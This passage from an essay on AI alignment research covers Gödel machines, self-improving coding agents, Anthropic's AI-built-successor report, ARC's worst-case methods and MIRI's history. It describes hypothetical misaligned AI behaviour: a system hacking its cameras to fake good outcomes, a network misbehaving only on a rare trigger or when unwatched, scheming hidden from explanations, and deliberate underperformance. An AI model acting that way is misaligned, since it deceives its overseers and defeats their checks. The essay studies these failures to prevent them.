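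If the machine leaves its code alone, it might find a better rewrite later, so a rewrite must also be better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources. The machine judges every rewrite by its current utility function, so it adopts a new goal only if it can prove that doing so serves the old one.

A Gödel machine may be unable to prove many rewrites useful. If the travel assistant were a Gödel machine, it might prove that a faster way of sorting fares gives the same order as the old one, which requires no trust in future proofs. But suppose a rewrite would install a proof searcher that could find proofs the present one never could. To predict the benefit, the machine seems to need the principle that whatever the new searcher proves useful is useful, and Löb's theorem again prevents it from proving that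 principle.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and that in some artificial environments it would never change itself. He isn't worried, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much about it either. But people often improve software without proving anything, by trying a change and keeping it if it works.

### Improvement by trial

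Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving system on this principle. They consider proof impossible in practice, since even a new testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system began with a single agent, made up of a fixed language model and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored worse than its parent.

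After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, up from 20.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a version scored worse than its parent, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended that line. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, with which the original agent solved 19.0 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make the changes, progress soon levelled off.

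Others have taken the idea further. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

These results refute the idea that a system needs proofs to improve itself, but they are much weaker evidence about goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language model, so each new version was the same network with better tools, and people had set a fixed rule for choosing which agents to develop. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that do better on coding tests are also better at modifying themselves. This is reasonable because self-modification is a coding task, but coding scores have no similar connection to goals. The researchers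 warn that if the tests miss qualities such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

### AI at work on its successors

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how much AI development the company has handed to its own models. They report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a test where a model has to speed up the training code of a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

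All of these numbers come from a company that sells the models, and some rest on the models' own judgement. In one comparison, a copy of Claude decided whether a model or a human researcher had proposed the better next step in a research session. The best model won 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake. When the researcher's choice was strong, models won only about 20 percent of the time. People still choose the problems, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a system that designs its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned in December 2025 that such self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

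In an experiment close to the tiling problem, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is an experimental approach to trusting a more capable system, and it didn't need Löb's theorem. But researchers could compute the score only because they had the correct answers, and nobody has correct answers about what goals a successor will pursue.

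Favaro and Clark are uncertain what will happen to alignment if models come to build their successors. Aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop, or the rare misbehaviour of present models might compound over generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. They say people may not be able to build tools that show which is happening.

### Whether the problem is a prerequisite

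None of today's leading AI systems decides what to do by searching for formal proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of them from building a successor. Defenders can accept this, because they offered the problem as a test of understanding, not as a design. If nobody can explain how even a perfectly logical agent could reasonably trust a copy of itself, people probably don't understand what trusting a successor involves. Like Beth, defenders chose an idealized case because the mathematics for it existed. Demski and colleagues similarly say they began with abstract rationality because it was the easiest place to start.

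The reply is fair, but some of the test's difficulty came from insisting on proof, since Löb's theorem no longer applies once agents reason with probabilities. The remaining problem is how to judge the choices of a more capable system without knowing them in advance. That problem doesn't depend on logic, and people face it too when they decide whether to release a model that its predecessor largely built.

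Trial and error is less useful for checking whether a new version has kept its original goal than for checking its ability. A version that can't fix a bug will fail the test, but one that has acquired a different goal may fix the bug just as well. Small risks also add up. If each generation has a one in a thousand chance of losing the original goal, the chance that the goal survives a thousand generations is only about 37 percent. To show by testing that the risk is that low, developers would need about 3,000 independent trials per generation without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

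That calculation assumes nobody corrects a system that has lost its goal. People can compare every new version with what they originally wanted, not just with the version that built it, and retrain it if it has drifted. This works as long as they can judge the new version, and they may already be falling behind, since Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Aligning AI therefore does not require solving the Löbian obstacle, and solving it for agents that act on proofs would leave most of the practical problem unsolved. Whoever approves a successor still needs evidence about its goals that holds when the successor is more capable than they are. A theory of agency might supply that evidence, but so might better interpretability or experiments in which weak models supervise strong ones. As long as people approve the successors, this weaker requirement is premise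 2 applied to one more system. If the firm let the travel assistant approve its own successors, the firm would also need a reason to think that the assistant could detect a change of goals and would then refuse approval.

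## Worst-case reasoning about machine learning as another route

Christiano wants a way to align very capable AI systems without first having to say what a goal or an agent is. He takes machine learning as it is, with large networks and gradient descent, and looks for a training method that would work however the networks turn out. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions its reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work.

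### Building and breaking

Christiano describes his method in *My research methodology*. He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a way of training AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system. If he finds one, he revises or drops the proposal and starts again. The story has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely. He also rejects a proposal if the resulting systems couldn't compete with ones trained carelessly.

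His first example is training on human feedback. An AI system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans with high ratings. In Christiano's story, the system understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to hack the cameras. The faked video looks better than any real outcome could. He thinks this would probably happen eventually but is far from certain. For his purposes, it is enough that he can't find a contradiction in the story.

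Thinking of one such story is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. A method that held up against every story might also work for future systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent. He also thought there might be an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on in parallel.

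The method keeps premise 2, because it requires an alignment technique that still works when a capable system optimizes hard. It keeps part of premise 4, because good results on present models can't rule out a failure that appears only in later ones. But Christiano expects experiments to measure things that the success of any technique would depend on, such as its overhead, and perhaps to reveal failures that he missed.

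He drops the requirement that people define agency first. His own terms, such as "plausible story", are vague, and he compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when cryptographers started with stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. If alignment research goes the same way, the definitions will come from building and breaking proposals.

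### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) takes up the problem of the hacked cameras. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One of the system's networks, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. A good predictor will output a picture of a diamond while the tape holds, but it may also have to keep track of the theft, because the theft affects what the cameras will show if the tape comes loose.

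The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" gives the answer that the predictor's activations imply. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer.

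| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. Asking the reporter which one it is doesn't help either. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that tells questioners whatever they are likely to believe also claims to be completely honest.

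The developers could teach their labellers about photographs and add the third row to the training data. Then a reporter that predicts what those better-informed labellers would believe also gets a perfect score, and it fails on the next trick they don't know about. The developers could also favour simpler reporters. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, the direct translator might be complicated, while the human simulator needn't become any more complicated. A preference for simplicity might then select the human simulator.

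Christiano had already described scenarios in which two more elaborate proposals fail. The first was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge plans, for example by pointing out that a plan involves tampering. In his scenario, the system found its model of the world through an enormous search, which nobody can divide into pieces for assistants to check. The model includes events that no camera sees, such as what code is running on a computer. If the developers refuse to use this model, competitors who do will have better systems. If they use it, the assistants can't find out about the unseen events, and a plan that hacks the cameras may still look good.

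The second proposal, imitative generalization, replaces the incomprehensible model of the world with one that people can understand. The developers search for the most plausible understandable model that lets people predict the videos, then use it to check for tampering. Christiano imagines a system that represents the world as atoms and can easily read the camera's recording off them. A model that predicts as well as this system must include all the atoms. Specifying which atoms make up the diamond would complicate the model without improving any prediction, so the search would leave that out. People would predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there.

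He then found a mistake in his story. A computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer, which is the difficulty Emmy faces in the work on embedded agency. But the system could use a coarser description that is still alien to people, and the same problem would return. He therefore considered the proposal broken until someone improved it.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It presents this problem as closely related to ontology identification, which agent foundations researchers also study. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things people care about in a system's own model of the world.

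Experiments have been more encouraging than the stories. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' activations, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't output. It is weaker evidence about the vault, because the researchers planted the errors in questions people can answer, while Christiano's worst case is a system that relies on facts people can't check.

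### Presuming independence

A system can also pass every test because the condition that makes it misbehave is rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests are a poor way to find such failures, so ARC tries to estimate their probability from the network's internal structure.

Suppose the firm learns, by examining its travel assistant, that it will bill a stranger only if two conditions hold at once. It must have come across an unprotected account, and the customer's own card must have been declined. Each happens in 1 booking in 1,000. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the probability of both is

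$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

In 10,000 random bookings, the firm would see each condition about ten times, enough for a rough estimate of how common it is. It would have a 99 percent chance of never seeing both together. If no booking failed, the firm could conclude from these trials alone only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate from multiplying the two conditions' rates.

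The multiplication relies on what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose an engineer points out that a failure at the payment company affects 1 booking in 100, and that half of all unprotected accounts and half of all declined cards turn up during such failures. During a failure, each condition then holds in 1 booking in 20, so the firm presumes that both hold in 1 in 400 of those bookings. The estimate for all bookings becomes about 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times the first estimate. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 bookings would still have missed the problem 78 percent of the time.

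Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument by Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, which says that two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 never add up to a third whole number raised to that power. One version starts with fourth powers of numbers around 1,000. There are about a million pairs, and their sums are around a trillion, where fourth powers lie about four billion apart. If the sums land on fourth powers only as often as chance would suggest, the expected number of solutions is about 1/4,000, and it shrinks as the numbers grow.

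For squares, the same calculation gives about 500 solutions, and there are endlessly many, such as 9 + 16 = 25. For cubes, it gives about a third of a solution at every scale, which adds up to endlessly many, but mathematicians have proved that there are none. The presumption led to the wrong answer, and a closer look at the equation corrected it.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that updates its estimate in response to such arguments, the way people do. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. For instance, a firm that wanted its assistant approved might mention only the connections that lower the estimated chance of failure.

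ARC also assumes that surprising facts have reasons, so if a network's behaviour differs greatly from a simple estimate, some structure should explain the difference. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture states a version of this assumption precisely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain random neural networks as a test case for the conjecture.

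### Competing with random samples

Until 2025 ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. It then chose random sampling as the standard to match, and Eric Neyman explains the idea in Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's "matching sampling principle" holds that another estimator can do at least as well in about the same time:

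$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G - \mu)^2\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here μ is the true average output, σ² is the variance of the output and G is the estimate. The estimator receives an explanation of the network at most about as long as its parameter list. To stop the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs, which can be combined in about a billion ways, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. If someone tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time, a sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 ones, leave the rest at 0 and answer about 1/11,000,000, unless it received an explanation of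 why the output is always 1. This is sensible for a network that may behave well only when someone is watching, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

ARC's first successes include an estimator for untrained networks with random parameters. It works through the network one layer at a time, without running it on any inputs. Consider a neuron that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The estimator keeps such statistics for each layer, including how the neurons vary together, and uses them to calculate the next layer's.

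The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, mechanistic estimation sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. If N is a million, such an event happens once in a hundred million inputs, and a million samples would almost certainly miss it.

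These results are real but narrow. The estimator often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried to optimize it for the hardware. Its advantage is also harder to get in deep networks. The same paper used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but ordinary training did at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

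### Trained networks and ARC's other obstacles

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how this could help with alignment. During training, developers would record each new piece of structure that appears in the network and give those records to the estimator. The estimator would calculate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe, and the developers would train the network to lower that probability. In principle, they could correct a failure that had never appeared in testing.

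They would have to watch the training because a finished network might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond the program's output for each input. If a network's parameters were scrambled this way, interpretability would be hopeless in the worst case. An observer who had watched the network's structure form during training might still be able to explain it.

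But ARC has no method yet for trained networks in general. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last layer learns. Christiano says in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't fully explain even the simplest trained networks, but that no other interpretability method can either.

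Another obstacle comes up in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. A good explanation of a network must leave out most of its details, or it would be too long. Scheming may be a detail that doesn't affect performance in training, so a method that explains only what matters for performance could miss it. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC claims that the organization now has much clearer answers, but concedes that they may not be more comforting.

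Winer also admits that nobody at ARC seems able to say how "mechanistic anomaly detection" would work. This older idea is to notice when a system gets a good result for the wrong reasons, such as when a camera shows a diamond only because it is filming a photograph of one. ARC has mostly set the idea aside, although it would be the most direct answer to the vault problem.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* gives the organization about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every result of a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding these explanations for trained networks is not much harder than training the networks. Because the bet is specific, he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant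 chance of finding out within six to twelve months, an unusually short deadline compared with the hopes of most theorists in this debate.

### Why the worst case should govern

Many empirical researchers doubt that a failure should carry so much weight just because it is possible. In his essay on method, Christiano responds to the objection that his stories involve networks no one would ever get, such as one that simulates atoms. He expects real networks to be messier but to contain similar steps, including logical deduction and modelling physics at some level of detail. He doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking, since he knows of no proposal that relies on the thinking being complicated.

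The commenter who supplied the diamond example in the discussion of Demski's exercise objected that if researchers drop an idea whenever someone thinks of a way it might fail, they may end up with a tiny, contorted set of ideas and lose touch with the real problem. Demski replied that the person defending a proposal can test its assumptions by experiment. But he admitted he is biased against such evidence, because he doesn't see how to extend results from today's systems to far more capable ones.

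This criticism is strongest when people abandon a method because of a counterexample, and weaker when they use the counterexample to decide what to check. Mallen and colleagues took the second, more useful approach when they tested whether the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared was common in a particular setting.

Christiano's argument for ARC also doesn't require him to expect the worst. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants ARC to have a backup ready. He thinks most alignment researchers should work on understanding how present training methods behave.

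Another critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, thought ARC's ideas were good but its ambitions too large. The critic wanted ARC to help interpretability researchers test the assumptions they already make instead of seeking a universal theory. The reply from ARC's side called this probably the best critique of its agenda so far. Following the advice would mean giving up the worst-case guarantee, which is what mainly distinguishes ARC's work from other interpretability research.

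### Whether the confusion comes back

A defender of premise 3 can object that ARC has only moved the difficult concepts somewhere else. In the discussion of his return, someone asked Christiano what would happen if a chess-playing network decided to play badly in certain situations. He answered that ARC's method would never flag the network as not "trying", but its estimate of the network's chance of winning a particular game would drop. Similarly, people could ask for the probability that an investigation of some event would find something horribly wrong, and that probability would rise if the network started to take over.

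This replaces a question about goals with one about outcomes, so it doesn't need a definition of agency, though it does need an outcome that people can recognize. Christiano concedes that a system might take over in a way that no investigation would notice. He suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment, but calls even that far from bulletproof. He says people will at some point have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of what they observe and not only to the observations, which is the question of whether the diamond is in the vault.

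Another commenter argued that nothing inside a network determines which of its computations matter for alignment. An employee who ignores an instruction may be negligent or serving the manager's real purpose, depending on what the manager wanted and what else was going on. Winer partly concedes this when he says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI to. But the commenter's objection is mainly about human intentions, which a theory of agency might not settle either.

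Demski accepts both approaches in his 2022 use of the method. He treats the exchange between builder and breaker as cooperative, and lets the builder argue that a failure is improbable rather than impossible. Proposals and objections start out informal and become more exact as the obvious failures disappear. If the same vague word keeps getting in the way, it needs deconfusion. He thinks most of Alfonso's mistakes in the rocket dialogue come from not understanding this game, since Alfonso keeps offering plans without looking for ways they could fail.

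Demski also doubts that the result has to be a True Name in Wentworth's sense. His example is a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of the actions a trusted person might take, ranked by score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Whatever the flaws in the score, a harmful action can become at most 100 times as likely as it would be with that person. The guarantee gets weaker as the percentage shrinks, so a quantilizer fails under enough optimization. But its designers can calculate how much optimization is too much without knowing what a goal is.

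## Whether the conceptual work can be done in time: the record at MIRI

Christiano expects to find out fairly soon whether ARC's approach is failing. Researchers who work directly on the concepts have been trying for longer, and MIRI has committed more to that work than any other organization. Its history is the main evidence on premise 5, that direct conceptual work can repair people's concepts in time.

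Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It then spent several years mostly building communities of people who cared about the risks from AI. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent foundations its main focus.

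The table shows what followed. The later spending figures come from MIRI (2024) and MIRI (2025).

| Period | Main focus | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations | $1.7 million (2016) |
| 2017–2020 | New foundations for optimization, with agent foundations alongside | $1.9 million (2017) to $7.7 million (2020) |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a new plan | $5.4 million (2022) |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and communications | $7.1 million (2025) |

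MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that people can already make progress on foundational questions, and that this progress will make aligned systems easier to build later. Most of the questions it describes as tractable are about how to design an agent that autonomously pursues a given set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Its main topics are decision theory, logical uncertainty, how an agent can model a world that contains it, and how it can trust agents like itself.

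### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found the research hard to judge, so it asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reviewed the results, as did eight outside academics. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

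The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative.

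The comparison with a graduate student shouldn't carry too much weight. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff, partly to avoid judging older work that Christiano might have contributed to. MIRI had also predicted that, without much more time to discuss the work, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. No outside academic reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up.

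The advisers' view on timing has held up better. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or around 2032. Deep learning is the method behind today's leading systems. Given that estimate, MIRI should plan for roughly the scenario in which the advisers expected its research to be least useful.

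### Grants that grew while doubts remained

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did. It also valued MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem and hoped MIRI would draw more technical people into the field.

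A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributed this largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now had a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It gave another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant was the institute's largest so far and brought Open Philanthropy's support to about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget for two years.

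These four grants total about $14.6 million, but they are poor evidence that the funder had come to believe in the research, since a funder can sensibly pay for a small chance of a very valuable result. Open Philanthropy said of the 2020 grant that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgement had set the amount.

### Dewey's critique

In 2017 Dewey published an assessment of highly reliable agent designs. He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found existing theories such as AIXI unsatisfying for mostly the same reasons, and he thought that some mistakes in designing an advanced system could be catastrophic and impossible to correct. Still, he put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent, assuming little other alignment work was done, and at about 10 percent once he accounted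 for other work.

First, he doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. MIRI wanted a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason, and he knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit. He thought the most likely explanation for the lack of cases was that the approach was unpromising, though perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

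He also expected a promising theory to have won more support among AI researchers. MIRI stood outside academia and wrote in an unusual way, which might have put people off. He believed this had happened with its decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers had studied the decision theory closely and admired it, and he could rely on their judgment. He had no comparable endorsement for the rest of the research, and the reviewers from 2016 seemed to have understood what they were criticizing.

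Finally, Dewey preferred the alternative of training AI systems on human reasoning and on people's approval of the steps a system takes. Such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of people, since even a crude one would show that they don't approve of being killed. If the lack of a theory did cause trouble, he expected some of it to show up in weaker systems, where researchers could notice it.

Soares replied that small decisions made early can be very hard to reverse. His example was the decision in the early 1970s that the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. If the zero is missing, a program reads on into whatever comes next in memory, and this still causes security holes decades later. He thought a seriously flawed AGI was more likely to fail to work, or to be so visibly misaligned that nobody would want to use it, than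 to cause a catastrophe. Its developers might then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Another commenter suspected that Dewey's alternative looked better partly because fewer people had looked for problems in it.

Dewey was right that learning from people would suit machine learning, and companies now train their models on human feedback. The success of present products doesn't settle whether this will hold up in far more capable systems, which is the dispute over premise 2. Dewey still thought that enough of MIRI's research should continue for people to find out if he was wrong, because almost nobody else was doing it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that.

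### New foundations for optimization

In December 2017 MIRI announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations (MIRI 2017). It hoped to hire about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers.

The institute explained this by reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. People would need a long stable period to work out what such a future looks like, so someone would first have to end the present period of acute danger. The most likely way to do this would be with an AGI limited to a few specific scientific and engineering tasks. Its builders would have to be able to explain what every part of the system was working on, much as security experts can explain why a program has no hidden weaknesses. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align after they were built, so developers would need to choose an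 understandable kind from the start.

In its 2018 update, written mainly in Soares's voice, MIRI described its new work in general terms. It was looking for a replacement for gradient descent that would be about as widely applicable but transparent by design. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Researchers built software to test their intuitions. Soares thought it "very possible" that they could clear up enough confusion in time, and reported that none of them expected the research to end soon.

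Even with better research, MIRI's plan would have required companies to accept a slower or more awkward method for the sake of safety, because MIRI did not aim to match existing machine learning in efficiency or ease of use. This is the difficulty with what Rice and Manheim call precise specification. MIRI intended to share its insights with the leading developers and said it was on good terms with most of them.

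### Results that outsiders couldn't check

By 2018 MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI.

Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer gives a lower and an upper bound for each answer, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of two. This prevents hidden rounding errors but doesn't speed anything up, so publishing a discovery like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell beforehand which kind of insight a researcher was about to have. He reported that his colleagues thought more freely in closed sessions, because they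 no longer avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. He also saw little use in giving half-formed ideas to people who didn't share his confusion.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists, and it would help outside researchers less. The policy also means that much of the evidence for assessing premise 5 is MIRI's own word. For example, Soares mentioned in the 2018 update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and he promised a paper soon, or at least eventually. Readers of the update had no way to judge that claim.

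### The retreat of December 2020

A year after the update, MIRI still described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI (2020) then reported that the main project had, in Soares's words, "largely failed", meaning he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their primary focus. It had been moving too slowly for how close they thought AGI might be. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to different experiments.

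Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI did the work badly, another team might still succeed, and premise 5 could be true. If the problem was too hard, premise 5 is probably false unless the deadline changes. A flawed theory would be worse for MIRI, because its researchers might have been looking for foundations that don't exist.

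The search for an alternative to gradient descent, begun in 2017, failed, but the older work on agent foundations continued during and after it. In 2020 Garrabrant published his Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, whereas the usual model of an agent takes that boundary as given. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider, as is always the case for an agent like Emmy, who is smaller than her world.

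### From research to policy

Over the next two years MIRI supported both lines of research on a smaller scale and looked for a better plan, but its leaders found none. In the January 2024 update, MIRI said that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". It had therefore shifted in 2023 to pursuing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explaining to the public why one was needed. GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, so less time seemed to be left, while policymakers and ordinary readers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the new top priority.

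Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there at the time, thought research remained the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work in support of regulation, including theory that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leadership praised the team's "stellar work" and considered giving it a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski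 wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had used up much of his research time that year, and more than a month after leaving he had not found funding.

A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter was surprised, because a halt is useful only if people use the extra time. If the conceptual problems need solving eventually, the reader asked, why not keep sponsoring the people who work on them? The January update contains part of an answer. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align such systems, and would rather see research on improving human abilities so that more capable people could solve the problem later. That explains why they don't want to rush the work, but not why the next generation of researchers should start with fewer results to build on.

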